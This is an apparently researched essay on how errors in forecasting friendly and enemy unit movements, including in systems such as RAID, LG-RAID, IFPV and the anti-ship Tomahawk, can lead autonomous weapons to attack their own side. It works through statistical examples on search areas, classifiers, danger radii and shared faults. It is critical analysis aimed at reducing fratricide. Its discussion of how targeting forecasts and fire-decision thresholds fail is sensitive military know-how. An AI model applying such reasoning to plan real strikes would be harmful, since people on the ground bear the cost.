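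There are few military results. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to estimate where units would be at future times in a fictional U.S. Army exercise. When the researchers described the terrain in words, language models often misread the layout or confused directions. The models reasoned better when given simplified map images, a network of waypoints, and software that showed how far a unit had moved along its route. Newer models may read maps better, but the researchers say a human expert must verify the estimated positions over time. Because the exercise is fictional, there are no actual movements to check those estimates against.

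One recent simulated system comes much closer to a weapon that acts on predicted positions. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write battle plans and tests them against a computer opponent. The opponent uses a learned model to forecast the paths of important enemy platforms, then positions its defences and allocates its fire accordingly, without human intervention. Its average suppression rate was 31.8 percent higher than that of an opponent that followed fixed rules. That figure is for the opponent as a whole, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts were. The evaluation measures mission success, operational cost and deviation from the planned paths, but not attacks on friendly forces.

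Huang and colleagues trained their model with more weight on errors for high-value units, so that it would concentrate on the platforms that decide the battle. This matters for friendly fire because a forecast of friendly movements trained the same way would probably be less accurate for a lone supply truck than for a tank company, and the truck is also more likely to be somewhere nobody expects.

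### Forecasting an enemy from his aims

An opponent model needs the enemy's goals, his weapons, the terrain and a way to work out good moves for him, but it does not need recordings of how that particular enemy has moved. Michael Ownby and Alexander Kott, who worked on DARPA's programme in this field, called the general problem adversarial reasoning. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2005) describes CADET, an earlier Army planning tool that seemed to do adversarial reasoning but did not.

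CADET turned a commander's sketch of an operation into a detailed schedule of up to 500 actions. For each friendly action, it looked up a rule for the enemy's probable reaction, then one for the friendly response. If a unit was due to pass through another unit's lines, for example, the software searched for enemy artillery within range and assumed the artillery would fire. CADET never compared alternative sequences of moves.

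Nine Army and Marine officers graded CADET's plans alongside plans by human staffs for five scenarios, without knowing which were which. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4, an insignificant difference. The officers thought the software's plans anticipated the enemy several moves ahead. Kott and Ownby, who knew how it worked, considered this largely an illusion. This is a good reason to distrust expert approval as evidence that a forecast is accurate. The officers judged whether the plans looked sensible, and nobody fought the battles to see what the enemy would do.

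DARPA's RAID programme tried to forecast where enemy teams would move. One component of its software estimated each team's emotional state and intentions from its behaviour. Another made the forecast by searching for good moves by both sides, and a separate module looked for deception. In *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, Kott and Ownby (2005) explained that the software also had to make assumptions about friendly actions, because each side reacts to the other.

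Suppose a river has a bridge and a ford, and the enemy has enough troops to defend only one of them. If the software assumes that friendly forces will attack the bridge, it forecasts that the enemy will move there. If the friendly commander attacks the ford instead, the enemy may go to the ford, and the forecast will be wrong even though the software correctly modeled how the enemy would respond to an attack.

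### The RAID wargames of 2005

DARPA tested the software in two experiments in 2005, which Ownby and Kott (2006) reported in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*. Each battle lasted about two hours and took place within one square kilometre of a computer-simulated city. The friendly side had 18 four-man teams and five Stryker armoured vehicles. The enemy had 20 three-man teams, each with rifles and a grenade launcher. People controlled the teams on both sides, while the simulation calculated who could see and hit whom. The missions included defending buildings, rescuing hostages and capturing an insurgent leader.

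The same commander fought each battle twice from the same starting positions, once with RAID and once with a staff of two intelligence and two operations experts. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. The battle paused every 15 minutes for the commander to receive new forecasts, which reached up to 30 minutes ahead. RAID took an average of two minutes, and at most five, to calculate each forecast. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy, and in interviews afterwards they could not tell whether they had faced the software or the staff.

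RAID forecast enemy positions more accurately than the staff, whose distance error was on average twice as large. In some games it forecast the movements of 19 of the 20 enemy teams to within one building. An error might be that a team went round the left side of a building instead of the right. Both RAID and the staff improved as a battle went on and the enemy's destinations became clearer. RAID also recognised demoralised or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. It labelled one enemy team on the friendly flank cowardly, and the commander kept advancing without reinforcing the flank, which the team never attacked. However, the organisers had told certain enemy teams to act out particular emotions, so the software was looking for staged behaviour.

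The advantage in winning battles was much less clear. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of the 18 pairs, but a fair coin comes up heads at least 11 times in 18 tosses about 24 percent of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott gave the statistical significance as 81 percent, below the 95 percent that researchers usually require. The results are consistent with the programme's goal, which was for RAID to do as well as the staff, but they are weak evidence that it did better.

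The enemy players attempted nine feints. RAID detected four and the staff detected three, a difference that Ownby and Kott acknowledged is not significant either. RAID missed five feints even though it could see every enemy team in the game.

### Perfect information and obedient commanders

Both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit on the battlefield, "much like a chess game", in Ownby and Kott's words. This made it possible to compare the software with the staff on equal terms, but it removed the stale reports, ghost icons and missing units that make forecasts necessary for a weapon. For the next phase, DARPA planned to cut the initial knowledge of enemy positions to about 25 percent and to restrict later updates.

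The rules also required commanders to follow RAID's general recommendations and deviate only where necessary, because the organisers wanted the scores to reflect the software's advice. But RAID's forecasts of the enemy depended on its assumptions about friendly moves, and commanders were under orders to make those moves. In the river example, the commander would have attacked the bridge because RAID recommended it, the enemy would have defended it, and RAID would have received credit for a correct forecast. Ownby and Kott mention no such rule for the games with the human staff.

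This may have enlarged RAID's lead in accuracy, but by an unknown amount. The organisers could have checked by running RAID in the background during the staff's games, where it would not have influenced the commander, and measuring its errors. Ownby and Kott report no such comparison. The small battlefield also limited the errors, since no forecast within a one-kilometre square can be wrong by more than about 1.4 kilometres.

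The experiment's most serious limit for judging the risk of fratricide is that it did not evaluate forecasts of friendly positions. The software received the true friendly positions and forecast the enemy's. Repeating the experiment with the same success would not show that such a system can predict where a friendly platoon will be in half an hour.

### Movements missing from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which people use it. Suppose a developer trains a model on exercises in which 95 percent of the columns that reach a certain bridge drive across it. In a war, the enemy destroys the bridge, and every column turns off before reaching it. Unless someone updates the map, the model still gives a 95 percent chance of crossing, which was the rate in the exercises.

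Changes in drivers' behavior are harder to notice than a destroyed bridge. Drivers who fear drones may travel at night, spread out, leave the road or wait under trees, and the map shows none of this. If a carmaker's model handles a junction badly, the company can record more traffic there, but an army cannot collect data from a war before it starts, and its recordings of the last one involve different weapons and habits.

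Huang and colleagues made a similar criticism of systems that learn tactics by trial and error in a simulator. Such systems often depend closely on that simulator and may do badly with new platforms, weapons or deployments. The same criticism applies to their own forecasting model, which they tested in only one simulator.

Opponent models avoid some of this because they calculate moves instead of copying them, but their predictions can still be wrong if the enemy's aims differ from those in the software. RAID's developers based their scenarios on recent urban battles such as Mogadishu and Fallujah. If an enemy in such a battle wanted only to be filmed firing at a government building, software that assumed he wanted to destroy the building would wrongly predict where he would stand and how long he would stay.

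### Missing data from the worst places

A model can learn only from recorded movements, and combat destroys records. In Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, a researcher lists the hazards: platforms destroyed, communication links disrupted, and sensors infiltrated so that they supply bad data. Units under fire are more exposed to all of these than units on a quiet road, so the missing records differ systematically from the surviving ones.

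In an invented example, 100 platoons are on the move. Of these, 80 travel without incident and 8 of them halt, while 20 come under fire and 16 of them halt. Communications fail for 10 of the first group, including one that halts, and for 15 of the second, including 12 that halt. Developers train a model on the 75 complete tracks, in which 11 platoons halted, so it predicts about a 15 percent chance of halting. But the weapon relies on the model for platoons that have stopped reporting, and 13 of those 25, or 52 percent, halted. The model underestimates their chance of halting by a factor of more than three, and training it on more tracks from the same network would not fix the error.

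Developers could reduce the error by treating silence as information, since in this example a platoon that goes silent has probably come under fire. To do that, they would need to find out afterwards what happened to silent units, perhaps from vehicle recorders or interviews.

Radio links can fail even when nobody is attacking them, as they did in a field exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey, described in *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015). The researchers installed LG-RAID, which uses the same game-solving method as RAID's movement forecasts, at a command post, in a commander's vehicle and on soldiers' handheld devices. The software warned a squad leader when one of his soldiers approached a place where it predicted the enemy would be. The command post could not keep a reliable radio link to the training ranges.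 When soldiers walked deeper into the woods, they also lost contact with the vehicle, and their devices kept using the last analysis they had received.

That is sensible for an advisory tool, because an old warning is usually better than none, but it would be dangerous in a weapon that used the same analysis to rule out the presence of friendly soldiers. Radios and handheld devices also sometimes broke down, which left different parts of the system with conflicting information about the situation and made the analysis less accurate.

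Stevens and colleagues did not report how often the enemy was where the software predicted. They surveyed 11 soldiers, who rated the software 4.27 out of 5 for preventing surprise. That rating came from a question about whether the location of the estimated threat was easy to understand, so it does not measure whether the location was correct.

### Deception and adaptation

Many forecasting errors are accidents, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose by influencing what the sensors observe or what data the network carries. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical scout robot that takes location data from a mobile phone tower. An adversary feeds the robot false data, and it marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

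Forecasting can prolong the effect of a deception. A false movement that sensors observe for two minutes can distort predicted positions for the next thirty. Deception can also endanger friendly units if it leads software to predict enemy forces on a road that a friendly column is about to use.

RAID was designed to account for deception by producing several alternative estimates of what the enemy might be hiding, each with a likelihood, the assumptions behind it and links to the evidence. A commander can read the assumptions and reject an estimate that depends on a doubtful one. An autonomous weapon that receives only the most likely position has no assumptions to check, and after launch a person can reject the estimate for it only if the weapon keeps a radio link.

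An opponent who learns how a forecast works can also make himself hard to predict without faking anything. Suppose an enemy convoy can take either of two equally good roads, and its attackers can cover only one. If the convoy favours the northern road, a model trained on its past trips will predict that road, and the attackers will wait there. The convoy's best strategy is to choose at random with equal odds. Forecasts will then be right only half the time on average, even with more data or a better model. Real enemies seldom randomise this well, and one road is usually better than the other, so some predictability remains. It may shrink as the enemy learns that his routes are being predicted.

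The enemy players in the RAID experiments had little chance to learn the software's patterns and exploit them, because they did not know when they were facing it. This made the comparison with the staff fair. But it also means that the accuracy figures apply to a first encounter, whereas an army would use such a system against the same enemy for months.

### Friendly units that leave the plan

Friendly movements should be easier to forecast than the enemy's, because planners have the orders. LG-RAID's inputs included the friendly units, their positions and a schedule of their planned manoeuvres. During the mission, it replaced planned positions with reported ones whenever messages got through. Without those messages, its forecast relied on the plan.

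Units depart from plans for good reasons. A road is blocked, a neighbouring unit calls for help, or the enemy is weaker than expected and a platoon gets ahead of schedule. The American tank crews who almost fired on their own scouts in the Gulf War had reports that put the scouts behind them, and a computer forecasting from the same reports would have placed them there too.

Contact with the enemy is a common reason for these departures from the plan, and it is also when reports are likely to stop. So the forecast for a friendly platoon is probably least accurate when enemy forces are close to it, and commanders send weapons to those places. An average error across a whole brigade would hide this, because most of the brigade is parked or on quiet roads.

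As the river example showed, a friendly unit's departure from the plan can also make the forecast of enemy positions wrong. If a friendly company goes to the ford without reporting it, the software may misplace both the company and the enemy force that moves to stop it. It might then show no friendly troops at the ford while the two forces are fighting there.

### When two forecasts share an error

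Planners might try to protect friendly units by requiring two forecasts before an attack, one that places the enemy in the target area and another that places friendly forces outside it. This gives less protection if both forecasts can fail for the same reason.

If two forecasts are each wrong in 10 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1 percent. But if half of each forecast's errors come from a map that both use, the map misleads both in 5 percent of cases. Both are also wrong for separate reasons in about 0.3 percent, which brings the total to about 5.3 percent. That is more than five times what planners would calculate if they treated the second forecast as an independent check.

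Forecasts of friendly and enemy movement normally share inputs. At Fort Dix, the positions of friendly soldiers and the reports of enemy sightings reached LG-RAID over the same tactical network, so a lost link made both out of date. A map that wrongly shows a bridge as intact misdirects the forecasts for both a friendly supply column and an enemy retreat. If a clock error makes old messages look new, every track built from them lags by the same amount. Two models from different companies can share a fault if both learned from recordings of the same exercises.

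Comparing the forecasts can't reveal these errors, because the shared fault makes the forecasts agree. A separate source, such as a photograph of the bridge or a radio call to the platoon, might reveal them.

### Known unknowns

According to *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), the most common data problems in autonomous systems are data that is incomplete, low-quality, false, or different from the data used in development. All four occur in the cases above. Holland Michel's UNIDIR study *Known Unknowns* draws a more general conclusion from them.

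An autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects is complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. Combat interferes with all four conditions. According to the study, quoted in Popular Science, data from a real battlefield will always vary more than the data developers had when they built and tested a system. Holland Michel therefore concludes that some failures are certain to happen, though no one can predict what they will be.

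Popular Science gives an example of an error found in testing and one that testing missed. If tests show that a camera sometimes mistakes trees for people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people, and never did so in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt it until the shooting is over. It is hard to give an example of this second kind of error for movement forecasts, because anyone who can describe the failure can test for it.

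The argument is convincing but incomplete. Cockburn (2025), writing as a systems engineer, likewise considers it challenging to plan for every situation in which a high-stakes autonomous system might operate. But "certain to happen" means only that a failure will occur eventually, with no indication of how often. An army would be right to treat a system that fails in one attack out of ten very differently from one that fails in one out of a million, even though both will eventually fail.

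Autonomous weapons differ from human-operated ones more clearly in how failures spread than in how hard they are to foresee. A faulty forecast can go to every weapon on the network at once, whereas a tired controller makes a single mistake. Holland Michel also said, in a UNIDIR press release (2021), that autonomous systems are unique because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". It is doubtful that this makes them unique, because few people would have predicted that changing the batteries in a GPS unit would lead to a bomb hitting American troops near Kandahar, and in that case a person read out the coordinates.

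Spazian and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could have specifically anticipated. But everyone involved knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may give them a basis for anticipating harm, even if they can't tell when or how it will happen.

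## How a wrong forecast becomes an attack on friendly forces

A wrong forecast causes harm only through decisions based on it. Before an autonomous weapon attacks, planners can use forecasts to choose where it will search and to conclude that no friendly troops are there. The weapon's software can use them to identify which of several vehicles is the enemy and to calculate where to aim. If someone can still call the weapon off, they may let it continue because of a forecast.

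The danger to friendly forces depends on which side's position was forecast wrongly. Suppose planners expect an enemy company at a river ford and a friendly company at a bridge 3 kilometres away, and they send a weapon to the ford. If the enemy is at the ford but the friendly company has also gone there to fight, the weapon could hit friendly troops. If the enemy has left and the friendly company is still at the bridge, the friendly troops are safe unless the weapon widens its search and reaches them.

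If both forecasts are wrong, the enemy may have left the ford and the friendly company may have moved in after them. Every vehicle the weapon finds there is then friendly. This is more likely than it sounds because troops tend to advance into ground the enemy has just left, so a single retreat can make both forecasts wrong.

### Choosing where to search

Planners who can't see a moving target give the weapon an area to search. They assume that the target is still inside the area and that anything there that looks like the target can be attacked. A larger area is more likely to still contain the target, but it is also more likely to contain friendly forces that the weapon could mistake for it.

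None of the drones reported in Ukraine uses the predicted position of a unit it cannot see, but an earlier U.S. Navy weapon, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), did. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the TASM was in service from 1982 to 1994, and he considers it the first operational fully autonomous weapon. The Navy never fired it in combat.

TASM could fly much farther than the launching ship's sensors could see, so satellites, patrol aircraft or radio direction-finders had to find the target. Many of these did not report continuously, so between reports the Navy moved the target's track forward using its estimated course and speed, as software does for a column of trucks, according to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. The data was usually less than an hour old when it reached the firing ship.

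The anti-ship Tomahawk missile flew towards the target's expected position and began to weave from side to side some distance before reaching it. It searched for enemy radar signals and used its own radar to lock on to a ship, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) explained that the missile had to search the area the target could have reached at maximum speed since the launch. The need to search cut the missile's effective range from 450 nautical miles to about 250.

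Counting a ship's movement only from the missile's launch underestimates how far the ship could have gone if the last sighting was already old. At about 500 knots, TASM needed half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles, and a 30-knot ship can travel 15 nautical miles in that time. If the sighting was an hour old at launch, the ship could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of the sighting by the time the missile arrives, and the area to search is nine times as large.

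Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on TASM, told Scharre that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". The target's position became more uncertain during the flight, and the missile could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant ship in its path. The missile's radar receiver could help only if the target was transmitting. McGrath thought commanders might accept the risk in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but would probably not get permission to fire in a smaller conflict. He also didn't want to waste an expensive missile on an area that might contain no target.

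In a simulation in the 1980s, the Navy wanted 90 percent of the missiles to hit the intended ship. Of 139 missiles fired, 17 did, while 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. Naval Gazing does not identify the simulation, so these figures deserve some caution. If they are right, 61 of the 78 missiles that hit a ship hit the wrong one. Most of those 61 hit enemy ships because most of the ships near the target were probably enemies too. There is no figure for friendly ships. On land, where the two sides may be a few hundred metres apart, similar errors would be much more dangerous for friendly forces.

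The Pentagon later rejected another searching weapon, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, partly for this reason. According to Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, it could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It did well in tests, but officials thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer.

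### Declaring an area free of friends

Planners who approve a search area also assume that no friendly unit is inside it and that none will enter before the weapon has finished. A mistake about where friendly units are or will be can make this assumption false, even if the forecast of enemy positions is accurate.

Commander Cuccias, a former naval officer, criticized this assumption in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1985). He asked how the Navy could fire Tomahawks at ships nobody could see when it didn't know whether friendly or neutral ships were close by. One of the evasive answers he listed was that other shipping "shouldn't be there", which assumes that ships are following a plan without checking. Cuccias wanted to send an unmanned aircraft to look first. It would search a circle with a radius equal to the error in the first report plus the distance the target could have sailed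 since.

Even that circle could be too small. In his scenario, the first report had a "circular error probable" of 100 miles, meaning that the ship's true position would be within 100 miles of the reported one only half the time. A ship that started farther away could easily still be outside the larger circle when the aircraft arrived.

Friendly units must also stay out of the area for as long as the weapon keeps searching. Suppose that at launch a friendly column is 8 kilometres outside the area and driving towards it at 20 kilometres an hour. The column is still outside when the weapon arrives ten minutes later, but it enters 14 minutes after that. Israel's Harpy, an autonomous weapon that hunts for radars, can search for two and a half hours, according to *Army of None*. A column at that speed can cover 50 kilometres in that time, so planners would have to forecast the movements of units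 that are far from the area at launch.

Telling friendly forces where a weapon is can be easier than forecasting where they will be. The U.S. Navy took this approach with CAPTOR, a mine fielded in 1979 that lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo. Robert Work considered the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, partly because friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and keep away. This works only if the warning reaches every friendly crew, and a platoon that has lost its radio could neither receive the warning nor report its position.

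Restrictions on where a weapon may operate can also depend on forecasts that are easy to overlook. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), law professor Charles Trumbull describes an imaginary drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles with 99 percent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. He suggests using it at night and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, because the buses are generally parked there then, with no children on board.

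This is sensible, and would probably prevent most of the mistakes. But it doesn't make the drone better at recognising a bus. Its operators are relying on a forecast of where buses spend the night, which would be wrong if drivers were using them to evacuate a town. Similarly, a weapon that confuses friendly and enemy trucks may be safe to use on a road reserved for the enemy's retreat, but it could attack a friendly truck that turns onto that road by mistake.

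### Labelling a vehicle by where it is

A weapon that finds several ships or vehicles must choose between them. Its software can compare each one's position with the enemy's predicted position and discard those too far away. This assumes that the enemy is near the predicted position and that friendly forces are not. If the enemy has moved on and a friendly ship or vehicle has arrived, the software may discard the enemy and keep the friendly one as a possible target.

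A simulation video by Lockheed Martin, maker of the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile discussed in *Army of None*, shows a missile narrowing its choice in roughly this way. The missile detects five ships. An "area of uncertainty" first surrounds all five, then shrinks to include only three. The missile scans these and picks one that matches the ship it was sent to destroy. The video doesn't explain how the area shrinks. If the software uses predicted movement, the final comparison must catch any bad prediction, which it can do only if the remaining ships look different from the target.

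People make the same inference. In 1941 the American coast guard cutter *Northland* was looking for survivors of torpedoed ships when it came within six miles of the battle in which the British sank the battleship *Bismarck*. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the British took it for one of *Bismarck*'s escorts and trained their guns on it, but recognised it at the last moment.

An accurate classifier, software that sorts detected vehicles into categories, reduces the danger. But how often its "hostile" label is wrong depends on how many friends are in the area. With f for the share of vehicles that are friendly, h for the chance that the classifier calls a friend hostile and e for the chance that it calls an enemy hostile, Bayes' rule gives

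P(friend, if called hostile) = fh / (fh + (1 − f)e)

In an illustrative case, a forecast puts the share of friendly vehicles in an area at 5 percent, and the classifier labels 90 percent of enemy vehicles and 10 percent of friendly vehicles as hostile. At that share, 50 of 1,000 vehicles are friendly. The classifier labels 5 of those 50 as hostile, along with 855 of the 950 enemy vehicles. The chance that a vehicle labeled hostile is friendly is therefore 5 in 860, or about 0.6 percent.

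If half the vehicles are friendly, the classifier labels 50 friends and only 450 enemies hostile. The chance that a vehicle labeled hostile is a friend rises to 10 percent, even though the classifier's error rates have not changed. At the ford that friends have taken over, every vehicle it labels hostile is a friend. If ten friendly vehicles are there and the classifier's errors are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of labeling at least one of them hostile. A weapon that keeps searching until it finds a target will then attack a friendly vehicle.

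Some software might combine the forecast with the classifier's answer before deciding whether to attack. This is statistically sound if the forecast is right. Suppose the forecast is that only 1 percent of the vehicles are friendly, and that the classifier labels 90 percent of friendly vehicles and 90 percent of enemy vehicles correctly. If the forecast were right, then out of 1,000 vehicles the classifier would correctly label 9 as friendly and wrongly label 99 enemy vehicles as friendly. The software would therefore calculate that a vehicle labelled friendly was 92 percent likely to be an enemy, and would attack it if the threshold for attacking were 90 percent. If such a confident forecast is wrong, the software can attack a friendly vehicle even though the classifier identified it correctly.

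### Choosing the point of attack

An attack that hits the right enemy can also kill friendly troops. Planners assume that these troops will be outside the danger radius, the distance from the point of attack within which the risk to them is unacceptable. To justify this assumption, they need to know where the troops will be when the weapon explodes.

In another illustrative case, a forecast puts a friendly unit 3 kilometres from the target, and all the uncertainty lies along the line between them. The danger radius is 500 metres. The forecast's stated spread is 1,040 metres, the figure calculated earlier for a column that last reported ten minutes ago. The unit is in danger if its true position is 2,500 to 3,500 metres from the forecast position, in the direction of the target. An error of 2,500 metres is 2.4 times the spread, so if errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the unit is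 inside the radius is about 0.8 percent.

If the true spread is twice as large, an error of 2,500 metres is only 1.2 times the spread, and the chance is about 7 percent. Doubling the spread makes the risk about nine times as high. The forecast position has not changed and is still the best single guess, so planners who look only at the distance on the map would miss the increase.

An error in the enemy's predicted position can raise the risk even more. Suppose the weapon finds its target 2 kilometres closer to the friendly unit than planners expected, and attacks it there. The friendly unit's predicted position is now only 1 kilometre from the point of attack. With the original spread of 1,040 metres, the unit has a 24 percent chance of being inside the danger radius. The safety calculation, though correct, was for the original point of attack and doesn't apply to this one.

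The bell curve may also be the wrong shape. Suppose the column was driving away from the target area, and the point of attack is 300 metres beyond its last reported position. If the column has a 5 percent chance of halting in each minute, as in the earlier example, the chance that it stopped before it got clear of the danger radius is about 12 percent, compared with the 0.8 percent that the bell curve gave for the same distances.

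A very uncertain forecast can make an attack look safe. As the forecast's stated spread grows, the calculated chance that the friendly unit is inside the danger radius rises to about 8 percent, at a spread of roughly 3 kilometres. It then falls, because the unit's possible positions cover more and more ground, and at a spread of 50 kilometres it is back to 0.8 percent. A weapon programmed to attack whenever the chance is below 1 percent would therefore attack with almost no information about where the friendly unit is.

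Some weapons can attack in many places. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small munitions, and each can find and attack its own armoured vehicle. The usual target area, according to Work, is 1,500 by 500 feet, or up to 15 acres if the bomb releases them from higher up. Planners have to measure the danger radius from the edge of that area because they can't know which vehicle each munition will attack.

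### Letting the attack continue

Once the weapon is in the air, it may still be able to abort the attack. Continuing makes sense only if the situation still matches what the planners assumed at launch. New information might show that it doesn't, but the weapon may have no way to receive it, and what it does receive can be misleading.

For example, a forecast places six enemy vehicles at a ford, and a weapon arrives and detects six vehicles. If a friendly company also has six vehicles, this match doesn't confirm that the vehicles are enemy, because the weapon would have detected six either way. The detection shows that someone is at the ford, but it doesn't change the odds between friend and enemy. Only something that differs between the two, such as the vehicles' shape or direction of travel, can change those odds.

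A missing message can also lead to an attack on friendly forces. A weapon instructed to attack unless it receives a message not to will attack if the friendly company's warning never gets through, and units tend to stop reporting when they are fighting.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical near miss. Software labels a convoy hostile with 92 percent confidence, and operators with seconds to decide authorise a strike. Just before the weapon's release, a separate intelligence team learns over a delayed voice link that the convoy is made up of allies in unmarked vehicles, and the operators stop the attack. The correction comes from outside the system that mislabelled the convoy, and if the weapon had already been in flight, the correction could have reached it only by radio.

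McGrath wanted a data link more than autonomy because it would let a ship send the missile updates on the target. The Navy planned to field a new anti-ship Tomahawk on destroyers by late September 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and Army Recognition reports that the missile has a two-way link. Sauer and Fabey (2026), in *US forces employ suspected new variant of Tomahawk cruise missile*, identified what may be this missile in a photograph from the war with Iran. An update can correct an old forecast, but an update based on the same faulty track repeats the error.

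### One error, many attacks

A person who bombs the wrong target can stop after the first mistake, but Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that an autonomous weapon can repeat an error before anyone intervenes. He assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions and asks how much damage it could do when it fails.

His answer depends on how long the weapon can keep failing, how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel. He compares two weapons that home on radars. HARM, the missile that hit an American radar in 1991, flies for about four and a half minutes, so it can find a wrong target only near where someone aimed it. Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across one. But each Harpy can destroy only one radar, while an autonomous drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target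 after another until it had fired them all.

If a person has to approve every shot a drone takes, the first mistake may still happen, and the operator may not realise anything is wrong until afterwards. But the operator can then refuse to approve the next shot, which limits the damage. For Scharre, this is the main reason to keep a person involved.

The same fault will probably be in every copy of the weapon. Scharre warns that this could lead to "mass fratricide", in which many weapons attack friendly forces at once. People make mistakes too, he says, but thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake.

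The average error rate isn't enough to compare the risk from human crews and autonomous weapons, because a fault shared by many weapons can cause many attacks on friendly forces at once. In a hypothetical case, if each of 100 crews has an independent 2 percent chance of attacking friendly forces, there will be two such attacks on average and practically no chance of 20 or more. If 100 autonomous weapons instead share a fault that has a 1 percent chance of appearing and makes them all attack friendly forces when it does, the average falls to one attack. But there is also a 1 percent chance of 100 attacks, and an army might not recover from that many.

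A wrong forecast could cause the same error even in weapons with different software, if they all receive it. Suppose a network places a friendly brigade 10 kilometres behind its true position. Every weapon that uses the network will treat the brigade's vehicles as out of place, whether it is a drone searching with a camera or a missile searching with radar. Scharre wrote about faults in weapons generally, not movement forecasts, but his argument seems to apply particularly well to such forecasts.

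Human variety is less certain to protect against this kind of error, because a hundred crews looking at the same wrong map can all make the same mistake. But crews also have other evidence, such as the hot wheels by which the American gunner recognised his own side's vehicles, so some of them will probably notice the error. Identical cameras are more likely to all miss the same thing.

### Human mistakes and holding fire

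One reply is that people often misidentify friends too. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan that attributed about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by U.S. forces to misidentification, mostly by human operators. He says misidentification is also a leading cause of fratricide, and expects better software to reduce both.

He may well be right, but the Afghan figures don't show it. People made nearly all the decisions to attack, so they would have made most of the mistakes even if they erred less often than machines. A fair comparison would count errors per decision, for people and machines in similar situations. Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, but he is concerned about how much damage it does when it fails.

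A more direct reply to Scharre is that designers can build a machine to hold fire under uncertainty, and that fear and fatigue won't affect it. According to Work, American autonomous weapons compare what they detect with a library of approved targets and don't attack anything else. Pentagon policy also requires a weapon that can't finish its attack within the intended time to stop or get more instructions from an operator.

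A library protects friendly forces well if their equipment looks different from the enemy's, but much less well when both sides drive the same vehicles. Small Wars Journal describes a Soviet-designed T-72 tank in allied service, which software trained mainly on enemy T-72s might confidently label hostile. In that situation, the forecast may be the only way to tell the two apart, and it could be wrong.

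Holding fire also depends on the software estimating its uncertainty correctly. In the classifier example, a rule to attack only if the chance of hitting a friend is below 1 percent would permit the attack, because the software calculates 0.6 percent from the wrong forecast when the true figure is 10 percent. The rule would also permit the attack in the danger radius example, where the stated spread gives 0.8 percent and the true spread gives 7 percent.

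Scharre describes how researchers showed image-recognition neural networks pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence, which shows that a network can be highly confident and grossly wrong. The example doesn't show how often a current weapon would make such mistakes, because the networks date from about 2015 and the pictures were unusual.

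ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that older autonomous systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow fixed if-then rules, which engineers can in principle specify completely. Engineers can therefore check what such a weapon will do for any given input, but the input itself can still be wrong.

Designers can make a weapon depend less on the forecast, but it will then miss more enemies. Suppose they adjust the classifier in the example so that it labels only 1 percent of friendly vehicles hostile, but also only 60 percent of enemy vehicles. Even if half the vehicles are friendly, the chance that one labeled hostile is a friend falls from 10 percent to 1.6 percent. But the weapon now misses 40 percent of enemy vehicles instead of 10 percent. Commanders who believe the forecast that only 5 percent of vehicles are friendly will see little reason to accept that, because the original classifier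 already looks safe at that rate.

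## What friendly-fire shootdowns show about bad track data

Air-defence crews have shot down aircraft from their own side because their equipment showed an enemy missile or failed to show that an aircraft was friendly. Investigators have published much more about these mistakes than about any attack by an autonomous weapon. The U.S. Army's Patriot missile system and the U.S. Navy's Aegis combat system build tracks from radar data and help crews decide what each track is. No published account of the shootdowns mentions movement forecasts from a machine-learning model. But the crews, like an autonomous weapon, had to act on positions and identities that they could not check by eye.

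### The British Tornado, March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a U.S. Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait and killed both men on board. The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was heading straight for them. Their equipment sent a coded identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and got no reply, so they fired. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base.

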